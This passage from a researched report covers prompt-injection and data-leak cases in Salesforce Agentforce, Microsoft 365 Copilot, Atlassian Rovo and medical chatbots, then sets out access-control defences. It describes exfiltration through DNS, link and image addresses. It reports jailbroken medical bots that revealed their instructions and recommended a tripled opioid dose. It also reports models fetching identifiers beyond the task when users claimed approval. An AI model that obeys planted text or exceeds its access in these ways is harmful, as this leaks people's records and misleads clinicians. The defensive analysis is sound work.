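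Zenity published the third, SalesBleed, in September. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) explains that the planted text stayed in a lead until an agent processed it during normal business. The agent then looked up company names and deal sizes and sent them out through the domain name system (DNS).

Computers use DNS to find a website's numerical address from its name. Whoever runs a domain can see requests to look up names within it, so an attacker who runs one can receive data included in such a name, even if nobody opens the website. Zenity's method got past the Trusted URLs control, which Salesforce had introduced to stop leaks through links. Zenity reported the method in June, and Salesforce completed its fix on August 18.

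Zenity's test took only two kinds of business data, but according to its report, the planted text could have requested "anything the subagent's Query Records tool can reach". In a typical installation, that includes accounts and contacts. The amount a stranger could take would depend on the permissions the company had given the agent, which in many cases would cover far more than the enquiry it was handling.

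All three findings were demonstrations on a live system. Public forms have to accept text from strangers, so Salesforce could not block that text without defeating the forms' purpose. The fixes mainly restricted how data could leave, and researchers found another route after each of the first two.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and Atlassian Rovo

Some assistants search an employee's email and files with that employee's permissions. These permissions keep the employee from reading a colleague's private documents through the assistant, but they do not stop an outsider from using planted text to reach what the employee can read.

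The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an organisation's email and documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that one email from an outsider could make Copilot leak data from its context. Aim Labs called this the first "zero-click" flaw in an AI product, meaning the victim did not have to open a link or take any other unusual step. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2025 and said that nobody had used it in a real attack.

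The software developer Simon Willison classes EchoLeak as a familiar type of attack, in which planted text makes the model write private data into the address of a link to the attacker's website. The website records the address when someone follows the link. An image can make the attack work without a click, because the program that displays the answer may request the image automatically.

On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published for the network security company Cato Networks, announced three more zero-click routes for taking data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft* (Tamilselvan, 2026) reports that the attack could start from an email the victim had not read. Cato presents the work as its own research, although *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) attributes it to hackers and calls it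 a campaign in the headline. EchoLeak and ReLeak are both demonstrations on a live system.

Rovo, the software company Atlassian's assistant, searches Jira tasks, shared documents in Confluence, and connected services such as Slack. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a test in which a user uploaded a file with hidden text and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, added what it found to the address of the attacker's website, and opened it. The attacker could then read the tickets and documents in the website's log. When the user returned to the chat, it showed suggested changes to the tickets but no trace of the leak.

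The test also worked after an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation. That setting did not remove the separate tool that opened web addresses. PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw on May 23, 2026, and considered Rovo still vulnerable when it published on August 5.

At about the same time, Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) described a second attack, in which the attacker's instructions were in a link to Rovo itself. One click loaded them into the chat, and Rovo treated them as the user's own question. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the test obtained a private access key from Confluence by putting it into the address of an image. Atlassian fixed this flaw on July 8, but The Hacker News could not confirm a fix for the one PromptArmor found as of August 8. Neither team reported any use of these attacks against a real organisation.

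In PromptArmor's attack on Rovo, no one had to approve the request that sent the data out. PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, but The Hacker News fairly objects that the victim still had to give Rovo the file and ask a question.

Atlassian says Rovo enforces a customer's existing access controls across Atlassian's own applications and connected ones, and neither finding contradicts this. In both tests, Rovo fetched only documents the user was allowed to see, but those documents still reached someone who was not allowed to read them.

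### Permissions and outbound channels compared

None of these cases is a confirmed breach. The table covers the ones in which outsiders supplied the text.

| Case | Grade of evidence | Permissions used | What left, or could have left | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bunq | Demonstration on a live system | Customer's | Possibly login details, if the customer believed the message | The customer, by acting on the message |
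| Business bank | Demonstration on a live system | Customer's logged-in session | Email address; potentially other account data | Web request from code in the browser |
| Copilot Studio replica | Laboratory experiment | Agent's | A staff file and dozens of CRM records | Email |
| ShareLeak, Copilot Studio | Demonstration on a live system | Agent's | Customer data | Email |
| ForcedLeak, Agentforce | Demonstration on a live system | Agent's | CRM data | Web address |
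| PipeLeak, Agentforce | Demonstration on a live system | Agent's | Lead data | Email |
| SalesBleed, Agentforce | Demonstration on a live system | Agent's | Company names and deal sizes; potentially contacts | DNS lookup |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Demonstration on a live system | Employee's | Data in the assistant's context | Web address |
| Rovo, hidden text in a file | Demonstration on a live system | Employee's | Jira tickets and Confluence documents | Web address opened by the assistant |
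| Rovo, instructions in a link | Demonstration on a live system | Employee's | A private access key | Image address |

For an attack that steals data, the earlier formula for a leak needs a third factor:

P(leak) = P(planted text enters the context) × P(model follows it) × P(data gets out)

Each factor is conditional on the previous step having happened. The first is close to 1 for an agent that reads every form. Detectors and better training reduce the second, and limits on links, images and email reduce the third. Permissions do not appear in the formula because they mainly affect how much an attacker can take. A successful attack could expose one customer's transactions at Ana's bank, everything an employee can open in Rovo, or every customer record that a CRM agent can query.

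The third factor is hard to eliminate because ordinary features can carry data out. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox. But those emails could contain images from outside websites, and opening such an email could send data to an attacker, including links for downloading the user's files. Varonis cites another attack, SearchLeak, in which the assistant had no internet access and the data left through trusted services and the user's browser.

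Willison calls the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these would stop an assistant from leaking data to a stranger. The trifecta describes theft well but deception less well. In the bunq case, the assistant did not have to send anything to the attacker, because the harm began with what it told the customer. Even if Ana's bank removed every link, image and email function from its assistant, a stranger's payment reference could still make it tell her, in the bank's name, to call the stranger's phone number.

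## Patient-written text and clinical notes in healthcare assistants

Hospital records also contain text from outsiders. Patients describe their symptoms on intake forms and in online messages, and other practices send referral letters. Clinicians need this text to treat people, so a hospital can't easily keep it from an assistant that summarises charts.

### From an intake form to the clinician's screen

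Suppose Carl has a first appointment with Dr Mehta, whose clinic uses such an assistant:

1. Carl fills in the clinic's online form. Below his symptoms, he types instructions meant for an AI system.
2. The clinic's software files the form in Carl's chart under his patient number.
3. An indexing program cuts the form into passages. If the developers store the patient number with each passage but not the author, the system can't tell Carl's words from a nurse's.
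4. Dr Mehta asks for a summary of Carl's history. The search fetches the form, which she may read because he is her patient.
5. The model reads Carl's instructions with the rest of the chart. If it follows them, it can change the summary or use the assistant's tools with Dr Mehta's permissions.

As with a payment reference, every access check passes, and an ordinary request is enough to retrieve the planted text.

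The possible damage from instructions injected into a patient's text depends on which charts the assistant can open. If it can open only that patient's chart, the main danger is a false summary. If it can search every chart the doctor may see, the text could make it look up the doctor's other patients. The assistant would then be a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its access.

Carl would still need an outbound channel to receive what the assistant found, such as the portal replies, visit summaries and letters that clinics send patients. If the assistant drafts these, another patient's details could reach Carl in an ordinary reply. Dr Mehta might notice the other patient's name before sending it, but she is less likely to notice a false statement about Carl, since it would look like the rest of his history.

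Aptible, which hosts healthcare software, points out in a guide that a record summariser for clinicians and an intake chatbot for patients face very different injection risks. Carl could type his instructions into the chatbot and read the reply himself, but it may have access to few records. To use the summariser, he has to wait for a clinician to ask it a question, but it may have access to many more records.

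### Scenarios and one unconfirmed report

There is no publicly known, confirmed breach in which an intake note made an assistant leak patient records. Most accounts of this kind of attack are scenarios. *AI Enables Both Efficiency and a New Attack Surface in US Healthcare* (Cheek, 2026) names intake forms, portal messages and referral letters as routes for prompt injection. *Prompt injection attacks* (2025), by the British GP Armitage, describes the exposure of a whole practice's database, and Goh and colleagues describe instructions hidden in imported notes.

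*Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes an attack that does not leak data. An attacker plants text in a patient's notes, and when another clinician asks for a summary, the model adds a false suggestion that the patient has a particular condition. The paper says the attack could be replicated in healthcare, but its evidence is an attack on Microsoft's Bing chatbot through a web page. It also states that no large healthcare breach had been publicly attributed to an exploit specific to generative AI.

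HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026), published eight months later, comes closest to an actual case. It concerns an AI scribe, a tool that drafts clinical notes from consultations. A researcher at HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, saw a doctor using the scribe at an appointment in autumn 2025. Within two hours, the company's team had identified an attack that began with hidden text in an imported record or referral letter.

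When a clinician imported the document, the hidden text could make the model produce output that exploited a flaw in the scribe's PDF service. The service, which could read internal files and stored credentials, processed the model's output without checking it. HiddenLayer lists database passwords, cloud access keys and two weeks of transcripts of doctor-patient conversations among the exposed data. According to HiddenLayer, the scribe was used to document the care of more than two million patients a week.

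Limiting each doctor to her own patients would not have contained this attack, because the PDF service had far more access than any doctor.

Despite its title, the article does not report that a criminal used the flaw. HiddenLayer does not name the scribe or report any response from its maker. It also switches between what its team found and what an attacker could do, so it is unclear whether the researchers opened real transcripts. The account is about as strong as evidence from an anonymised penetration test, though HiddenLayer does not say that it had the maker's permission.

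Two other healthcare reports from 2026 do not describe prompt injection outside a laboratory. Loma Linda University Health (2026) disclosed that someone had inadvertently uploaded a file of patient information to an outside AI platform during an approved research study. Like Diaz's report of the Johns Hopkins upload, the notice does not describe an injection. The AI Incident Database has an entry on medical prompt injection, Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), but it reports a laboratory experiment.

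### Doctronic's notes for physicians

Doctronic, a New York startup, runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth clinic, and supplies an AI system that renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot scheme. In January 2026 Mindgard, a British company that sells AI security testing, attacked the live public chatbot using its own test accounts. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes the attack, in which the tester played the patient and used direct injection.

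The chatbot first disclosed about sixty pages of its instructions, which included an order never to reveal them. The tester learned that the model's knowledge ended in June 2024 and gave it fake official announcements with later dates. The chatbot accepted that regulators had suspended approval of COVID-19 vaccines. It also accepted a new standard dose of the opioid OxyContin, 30 mg every 12 hours, three times the usual dose.

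False advice may do little harm if only the person who planted it sees it. But Doctronic requires patients to talk to its chatbot before they see a physician. Before the appointment, the physician receives the chatbot's SOAP note, a standard clinical summary that ends with an assessment and a plan. When the tester posed as a man with chronic back pain and asked only for the standard dose, the note recommended the tripled dose. The note presented this as the system's recommendation, so the physician would not have seen it as a patient's request for an unusual amount of an opioid.

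The false dose also persisted after the conversation ended, because Doctronic stored the note and added it to the model's instructions in the user's later chats as medical history. According to Mindgard, a user could delete the original chat and start a new one in which the false dose was already present. An attack on an assistant's memory can work similarly, but here the stored text affected only the same user's chats and the physician who received the note.

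Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle replied that Mindgard had shown only that a chatbot could produce unsafe text in a single session. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026), he said that this text could not authorise a prescription or affect other users. He also said the Utah system was built differently:

- It takes medicines from the patient's records and can only renew existing prescriptions.
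- It is limited to a list of 190 medicines and cannot change doses.
- It checks doses against outside clinical databases and refers unusual behaviour to a physician.

Utah's Office of AI Policy also said the findings did not reflect the system in its pilot. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, responded that his company could not prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

Pavelle told Axios (*Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, 2026) that outside Utah a licensed physician reviews every prescription, and that Doctronic's programs exclude controlled drugs such as OxyContin, whatever a generated note contains. A persuasive message cannot change these fixed limits. They make a tripled opioid prescription very unlikely, but they do not stop a false claim about a non-controlled medicine from reaching a physician in a professional-looking note. Pavelle's point about a single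 session also does not address Mindgard's finding that the note carried over into later chats.

Mindgard did not request a prescription or involve a practising physician, so its test does not show whether a doctor would have caught the dose. It also did not access real patient records. The test demonstrates the first half of the intake-note route, in which a patient's false text reaches a clinician in a trusted form, but not that a clinician's own assistant would then follow instructions in that text.

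Mindgard sent Doctronic the details on January 23. Doctronic's support system closed the case two days later, and closed it again after Mindgard replied that the flaws remained. Mindgard published on March 3.

### Heidi Health's scribe

The attacker was in a different position in Mindgard's other healthcare test, which is sometimes grouped with this one. Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules* describes a February 2026 test of Heidi Health's AI scribe, in which the tester typed as a clinician would. More than 1,250 clinicians can use the scribe in New Zealand's emergency departments.

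The scribe disclosed its instructions, wrote a new set that removed its restrictions, and then followed the new set. Before the attack, it refused to diagnose an invented patient, as its instructions required, but afterwards it offered a diagnosis. It also explained how a doctor could steal a patient's identity. None of this exposed a patient's records, and a clinician misusing the scribe this way would already have access to the patient's chart.

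The main consequence may be regulatory, because some countries treat a scribe as office software but regulate a tool that diagnoses as a medical device. The Otago Daily Times' *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise* cites Australian media reports that Australia's medicines regulator was reviewing Heidi. The attack was a demonstration on a live system, and the company had fixed the reported flaws before publication. The company told Mindgard that its new safeguards blocked the attack, and Mindgard confirmed this on a test version on March 1.

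The disclosed instructions also show where patients' words enter the context, with labelled slots for the consultation transcript, the clinician's note and earlier documentation. In principle, a patient could try an injection by speaking during the consultation or by planting one in an earlier document. Mindgard tested neither method.

### A patient chatbot that exposed 1,000 conversations

Madrid-García and Rujas (2026), in *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, report a much more serious exposure of patients' words that did not require prompt injection. They examined a public chatbot that used eight documents, including education materials and scientific articles, to answer patients' questions about a disease. They do not name the chatbot, its developer or the disease.

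They began by connecting Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose AI model, to a browser. They told Claude, falsely, that they had built the chatbot and wanted to check whether it would reveal its instructions. Claude then tried eight approaches, including direct questions and requests for a translation and a poem. The chatbot generally deflected them, so an auditor who stopped there could have given it a good mark.

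The researchers then checked the rest of the application by hand with Chrome's developer tools, which show the data passing between a web page and its server. Each time a visitor asked a question, the page sent the server the chatbot's full instructions, the names of its models and its search settings. Anyone could therefore use the browser to read information that the chatbot had declined to reveal in conversation.

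The traffic also contained server addresses that required no login. The researchers could use them to retrieve the full text of all eight documents and the 1,000 most recent conversations. Each conversation record included a patient's question, the chatbot's answer, the time and a keyword. Another part of the site suggested earlier users' questions as a visitor typed.

The conversations covered several months and languages. They contained no direct identifiers such as names, but an unusual combination of details could identify someone, and people may ask a chatbot about symptoms or doubts they would hesitate to raise with a doctor. The chatbot's published description assured patients that it did not store personal information or chat histories.

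Madrid-García and Rujas reported the problems privately in April 2026, and the application went offline while the developers worked on fixes. Their demonstration on a live system comes close to a confirmed breach because anyone who looked could read real patients' conversations, but the operator is unnamed and has not publicly acknowledged the exposure. The researchers also caution against generalising from one chatbot.

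The developers needed to keep the settings on the server and require authorisation for every request. Strengthening the model's instructions or adding an injection detector, both common responses to a leaking chatbot, would not have helped. Even if the chatbot had refused every hostile question, anyone could have got the same information by querying the server directly.

Madrid-García and Rujas include role-based access control among their minimum requirements. It would have kept strangers out of functions meant for administrators, but limiting logged-in patients to their own conversations would also have required record-level permissions.

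Claude did not refuse any of the requests in the audit, including one for a program to extract the stored conversations, so attackers may get the same help finding ordinary web flaws.

### Experiments on harmful medical advice

Two larger laboratory experiments tested whether injected text makes a model give dangerous advice, so they are not evidence about leaked records.

Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, built a benchmark of 9,697 items from two public collections of medical questions. Only 1,226 of the items are attacks: 644 put the hostile instructions in the user's question and 582 put them in a retrieved document, such as a false update to a guideline. The rest are harmless or ambiguous questions. A model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. The main measure was:

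severe harm rate = answers scored 3 or 4 / all attacks tested

The researchers tested 13 models whose weights anyone can download. The table shows how five of them performed without added defences. "Any harm" means a score of 2 or more.

| Model | Direct, severe harm | Direct, any harm | Retrieved, severe harm | Retrieved, any harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | 77.6% | 7.8% | 53.1% |
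| MedGemma 27B | 67.2% | 74.6% | 26.6% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.6% | 94.0% | 37.5% | 59.4% |
| Meditron 70B | 94.0% | 97.0% | 53.1% | 81.2% |
| MMed-Llama 3 8B | 94.0% | 97.0% | 64.1% | 92.2% |

Extra medical training did not reliably protect MedGemma, Meditron and MMed-Llama. Planted documents caused severe harm less often than direct attacks, but caused some harm in more than half of the tests for every model.

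The exact rates are uncertain. The judging model gave usable output for only 72.8% of the attack tests, and the researchers counted the rest as unsafe, which is cautious for a safety test but may exaggerate the danger. They ran the main comparison on a tenth of the benchmark, and the number of judgements implies that each model faced only 131 attacks. The ranking of models on retrieved attacks also changed considerably with a different judge.

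Defences had mixed effects. Stronger instructions to put the operator's rules first reduced severe harm from planted documents from 7.8% to 1.6% for Qwen2.5-72B, but raised it slightly for Llama 3.1 70B. The benchmark places the hostile document in the context in advance, so it measures only what happens after retrieval. This setup matches the intake-note route fairly well, because a chart summary is likely to include the note. But a false guideline carries more authority than a patient's form, so the rates may not apply to intake notes.

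The other study appeared in the medical journal JAMA Network Open. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They used 12 medical situations, ran each three times per model, and repeated everything without the attack:

12 situations × 3 models × 3 runs × 2 conditions = 216 conversations

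In the attacked conversations, a program added hidden instructions or fake medical evidence to the patient's third-turn message. The models then recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without the attack. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did so in every attacked conversation, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36. The unsafe advice was still present two turns later in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

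The paper reports that 33 of 36 attacks (91.7%) succeeded in the most dangerous situations, such as recommending thalidomide in pregnancy, but that figure appears to belong to the next most dangerous category. The paper lists five situations in the most dangerous category, which gives 45 conversations, and its other results imply that 42 of those attacks succeeded (93.3%). The overall success rate does not change.

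In October 2025 the researchers tested the thalidomide case on three larger models, with five runs each. The attack succeeded in all five runs with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all three, and 15 runs are too few to estimate a precise success rate.

In this follow-up test, malicious code in the patient's browser changed her message before it reached the model. An attacker with that much control could usually also change the displayed answer directly. Carl's intake form gives him less control, because he can add text to his chart but cannot alter what Dr Mehta types.

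Neither study gave a model other patients' charts to protect. High rates of harmful advice show that injected text can influence a model, but they do not measure how often an assistant would disclose records.

### Why clinical access is hard to narrow

A hospital can reduce the damage from Carl's text by giving Dr Mehta access to fewer charts, but medical work makes that difficult. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) note in *Accessed, never disclosed* that the minimum necessary standard in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, exempts treatment. The standard therefore does not require a hospital to work out which parts of a chart a treating doctor needs.

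The earlier rule for nurses, that the patient must now be under the nurse's care, also needs an exception for emergencies. For a clinician u, a record x and a time t, a fuller version is:

allow(u, read, x, t) if and only if some role of u may read records of x's kind, and either x's patient is under u's care at t or u has an emergency override for that patient at t

It is hard to keep an accurate record of which patients are "under u's care". A nurse covers for a colleague during a break, a heart specialist advises by telephone on a patient in another building, and one doctor looks after several wards at night. The staffing system may record these changes late or not at all, so a permission check that relies on it will sometimes refuse someone who is treating the patient. Hospitals therefore have a strong reason to allow broad access and look for misuse afterwards, and an assistant that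 works with a clinician's permissions gets the same broad access.

An emergency override lets a clinician outside the care team open a chart immediately, usually after giving a reason that the hospital can review later. This relies on a person making the decision and answering for it. If an assistant could invoke the override, planted text describing an emergency might get it to open another patient's chart. Nobody has reported such an attack, but a hospital can prevent it by accepting overrides only through a separate control that the clinician operates.

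Lee, Banerjee and Lee provide evidence that models give too much weight to claims of approval. Their laboratory experiment used 100 invented patient records and five models, each of which could call a tool that returned names and other identifiers. Most tasks needed only clinical data. Each record's identifiers included a unique marker, so the researchers could check whether a model had repeated them in its answer.

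Under the three most restrictive policies, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus fetched identifiers they did not need in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials when the user simply asked for the task. When the user claimed, without evidence, that the workflow had approval, the rate rose to between 43% and 76%. GPT-5.5 made no unnecessary requests under the two strictest policies, and Claude Opus 4.8 made none under any policy. However, under one policy Claude also omitted 15.4% of the required requests. In an emergency, omitting a required request could be as serious as fetching too much.

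The claims of approval came from the user. The researchers did not test claims planted in records, and they measured unnecessary access to identifiers rather than access to the wrong patient's chart.

The experiment also shows why a hospital cannot review such access by reading the assistant's answers. Under the strictest policy, between 48% and 93% of the three models' unnecessary requests left no marker in the answer. Lee, Banerjee and Lee recommend that access logs record the task and purpose of each request the assistant makes. Otherwise, if the assistant uses Dr Mehta's login, a reviewer may be unable to tell which charts she chose to open and which the model opened.

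Even a perfect list of who is treating whom would not fully protect privacy, because one patient's note can mention several people. The invented patient in Mindgard's test of Heidi had a father who died of a heart attack at 62 and a mother with high blood pressure. A real note might also name a partner with an infection or a relative who donated a kidney. Permission applies to the whole chart, so anyone treating the patient can read about her mother, and so can the assistant. Removing the mother's illness from the chart would protect the mother's privacy, but the patient's doctor needs that information.

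Information can also end up in the wrong chart by mistake. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) describes a scenario in which a note-writing model suggests patient B's name while a clinician is writing patient A's discharge note, and the name stays in the note. B's name is then part of A's record, so record-level permissions would let anyone who may open A's chart see it.

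## Enforcing permissions before records reach the model

A bank or hospital can check permissions in ordinary software, so that a forbidden record never enters the model's context. Leaving the decision to the model is still risky with current models. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra passed only 86.1% of the tasks that required authorisation before it read a record.

Software can check permissions after the search selects passages, during the search, or inside the database that holds the records. Each method can keep Ben's records from Ana, but they differ in how often an honest user gets no answer and in which developer mistakes can make them fail.

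### Filtering after retrieval

With filtering after retrieval, the retriever searches the whole store under the service account. A program then discards every passage the user is not allowed to read and passes the rest to the model. Developers can add this filter to an existing search without rebuilding the index.

An injected instruction cannot change which passages the filter lets through, as long as the filter takes the user's identity from the login, not the model's output. The instruction can still change what the model does with the permitted passages and, if the model also writes the search terms, which of those passages the search finds.

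The filter may leave nothing at all, however. Suppose Dr Mehta may read 2% of the passages in her hospital's store, and each search returns 20 passages before filtering. If a passage's relevance to her question is independent of whether she may read it, then:

expected number left = 20 × 0.02 = 0.4

P(none left) = (1 − 0.02)²⁰ = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

In about two-thirds of her searches, the model would receive no records. It would report finding nothing, even if a useful passage she was allowed to read ranked 21st.

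Assuming independence is pessimistic for some questions. If Dr Mehta asks about Carl by name, the search will probably favour his chart, which she is allowed to read. The assumption is more realistic if she asks whether any of her patients has reacted badly to a particular drug, because the closest matching passages could come from any patient's chart.

The hospital could retrieve more passages before filtering. It would need 149 to give her a 95% chance of getting at least one passage she is allowed to read, and 250 to leave her five on average. It could also widen her access to 20% of the store, in which case an average of four passages would remain after filtering and only about 1% of searches would return nothing. Complaints about missing answers would stop, but an instruction planted in one chart could reach ten times as many passages through her account.

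*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that developers tend to give agents broad tools and credentials from the start, because agents are useful for their ability to choose how to do a task. The paper recommends judging access controls by the attacks they prevent, the legitimate requests they refuse, and the burden they place on users.

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) measured the shortage of permitted passages in a laboratory experiment. Their system fetched 25 passages to deliver five. They scored its recall, the share of the best permitted passages that it delivered.

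| Passages in the store | Recall after filtering |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

No forbidden passage got through at any store size. The recall figures equal 100/N for a store of N passages. Dr Mehta's arithmetic gives the same result for a user who owns 20 passages regardless of the store's size, because an average of 25 × 20/N passages survive out of the five wanted. If that explains the figures, the cause is the user's shrinking share of the store rather than the store's size. A clinician who can always read 2% of the store would have the same recall problem with 10,000 passages as with ten million.

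*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 papers on protecting retrieval-augmented systems and concludes that late access checks are far riskier than early ones. It cites a study by Namboothiri in which filtering after retrieval exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of basic queries. This seems to contradict the zero leakage that Arceo and Narsing found, but both results could be right if Namboothiri counted forbidden passages that the search returned to the application, whether or not they reached the model. Passages that never reach the model can still do harm if, for example, the application sends them to an outside company's reranker before filtering them.

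A system can check for protected content as late as the finished answer. Liu and colleagues tested such a check in a laboratory experiment, using a program that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. This eliminated long verbatim copying, but an attacker who adapted to the replies still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from the model Qwen3-8B within three questions. The attacker recovered only 3.3% after one question, so a single-question test would have missed most of the leakage.

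### Filtering before retrieval

Filtering before retrieval restricts the search to records the user may see. Arceo and Narsing write the requirement as a set. For a question q, a user u and a store D, the search should return:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here θ is the minimum relevance and P is the access policy, which accounts for who is asking, as the similarity formula did not. The application could look up which patients are under Dr Mehta's care and restrict the search to their patient numbers. The search would then return the 20 best passages from her 2% of the store, so she would no longer need wider access to get an answer.

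The database has to apply the permission condition while it searches. Some indexes find the nearest passages first and then test the condition on those, which can leave too few passages the user is allowed to see. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that can filter during the search, with a second check on the results in case the filter fails.

They tested the approach on 300 documents divided equally among invented finance, engineering and legal departments. The policy compared attributes of the user, such as team and project, with those of each document, which makes it a record-level permission. Users from one department asked 300 questions about another department's documents. Filtering reduced the share of these questions that returned at least one forbidden passage from between 98% and 100% to zero.

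The researchers also made 90 direct injection attempts, in which users claimed another role, for example, or tried to override the instructions.

| Where the assistant's program ran | Leaks without filtering | Leaks with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| On the user's side | 72 of 90 (80.0%) | 0 of 90 |
| On the server | 56 of 90 (62.2%) | 0 of 90 |

The injection attempts caused leaks less often than ordinary questions did. Arceo and Narsing attribute the leaks to normal relevance search, so most of these attackers could have obtained the same data by asking an ordinary question.

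The zeros are also stronger evidence than a language model's clean score over 90 attempts would be. A model may fail on the next wording, but the filter does not interpret the question, so rewording it cannot change what the filter allows. The test mainly checks that the software applies the policy correctly. Both researchers work at Red Hat and tested their own open-source implementation on a small, tidy collection, so the result does not show how often banks make mistakes in writing such policies.

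A bank should run the filter on the server, so that someone who alters the app cannot skip it and call the unrestricted search. In the experiment, filtering worked equally well on the user's side, but without this protection. The filtered search took about 19 milliseconds longer, compared with three to seven seconds for a hosted model to write the answer.

With this design, the model receives only permitted passages, and an injected instruction can affect only which of them the search finds and how the model uses them. This no longer holds if the model fills in the filter. As with customer numbers in query templates, the application should take Dr Mehta's identity from her login and check that any patient the model selects is on her current list.

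### Row-level security on the six transactions

Row-level security places the condition inside the database, which then applies it to every query. An administrator might write this policy for the bank's transactions table:

`CREATE POLICY own_rows ON transactions USING (customer_id = current_customer())`

Here `current_customer()` stands for a function that returns the number of the customer who is logged in. For a user u, the database combines the policy with whatever condition the query contains:

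rows returned = {x : policy(u, x) and condition(x)}

An injected instruction can change the query's condition but not the access policy. The database combines the two with "and", so no condition can select rows the policy doesn't allow.

In the faulty query from the banking chatbot test, the model had dropped the condition on the customer number. On the six-row table, that query is:

`SELECT date, payee, amount FROM transactions`

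With the policy in force and Ana logged in, it returns only her payments to the grocer and the railway and her salary, not all six rows. Other harmful conditions fail in the same way:

| Condition the model writes | Rows without the policy | Rows with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 6 | 1, 3, 6 |
| `customer_id = 101 OR customer_id = 102` | 1 to 6 | 1, 3, 6 |
| `customer_id = 101 OR amount < 0` | 1 to 6 | 1, 3, 6 |
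| `customer_id = 102` | 2, 4, 5 | none |

Totals are protected too. If Ana asks how much she has spent and the model's query omits the condition limiting it to her payments, the database still adds up only her payments and returns 73.50 instead of 1,067.10.

The model receives Ana's rows and none of Ben's. It can still misdescribe Ben's records, for example by telling Ana that he has no transactions because the last query in the table returned nothing. An instruction planted in a payment reference can also make the model misuse Ana's own access. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' actions, gives the example of a transaction record that instructs an agent to transfer money to an attacker.

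The policy also requires the database to identify who is making the request. In PostgreSQL, administrator accounts bypass row-level security, and by default so does the account that owns the table. The chatbot that Pandya tested used an administrator account, so a policy would have had no effect on it.

A bank with two million customers may not want to give each one a database login. Its application can connect through a single restricted account and tell the database which customer it is serving at the start of each request. But if the application stores the customer's ID in an ordinary PostgreSQL session setting, a query can change it. A model that writes its own SQL could then be misled into switching to another customer's ID, much as models forged the stored scope in the experiment by Baig and colleagues. The ID has to come from a source that the model's queries cannot change, such as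 the user's own database login.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two search systems in a laboratory simulation. One searched for similar passages and then filtered them in application code that included realistic bugs. It leaked another client's documents in two of 1,000 queries (0.2%). The other combined the search and the client's number in one PostgreSQL query and leaked nothing. Liu and colleagues cite this difference as evidence for row-level security.

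Two leaks are too few to establish a difference between the systems. A system that leaked on 0.2% of queries would have about a 13.5% chance of answering 1,000 queries without a leak. It is also unclear whether the system with no leaks used row-level security. The query that Budigi and Sirigiri print contains the client's number in an ordinary WHERE condition, which a developer, or a model writing SQL, could leave out. Database policies are meant to prevent that omission. This measurement therefore adds little to the case for row-level security, which rests on how databases combine conditions.

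### What the guarantee covers

Enforcing permissions before the model reads anything gives an exact guarantee: the model cannot reveal a record it never received. Filtering before retrieval can provide a strong version of it. If user u may not read record x, then x should make no difference to the answer:

P(answer to u | x is in the store) = P(answer to u | x is not in the store)

Filtering after retrieval keeps the text of x from the model but does not satisfy this equation, because x can still occupy one of the 20 places in the search results. Suppose a nurse knows that a question about methadone normally brings up a certain guideline. If she adds her neighbour's name and the guideline disappears, she may guess that it was displaced by passages about the neighbour and methadone that she is not allowed to see. A hospital could prevent this by filtering records before the search ranks them.

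The guarantee covers only which records reach the model, so an answer to Ana may still contain facts about Ben. The model may repeat a payment to him that appears on her own statement, or it may guess something true about him.

Arceo and Narsing state four assumptions behind their own version of the guarantee, and a bank or hospital needs several more. Together, the conditions are:

- The login system identifies the user correctly.
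- Each record has the right ownership label, and neither users nor the model can change it.
- The software checks permission before it assembles the context, since the model may repeat anything it receives.
- The database applies the filter as instructed.
- Every route into the context has the same check, including links between records, memory and stored answers.
- The permission is still valid when the system uses the record.
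- The model has not learned the record in training.
- Only people who may read the underlying records see the answer.

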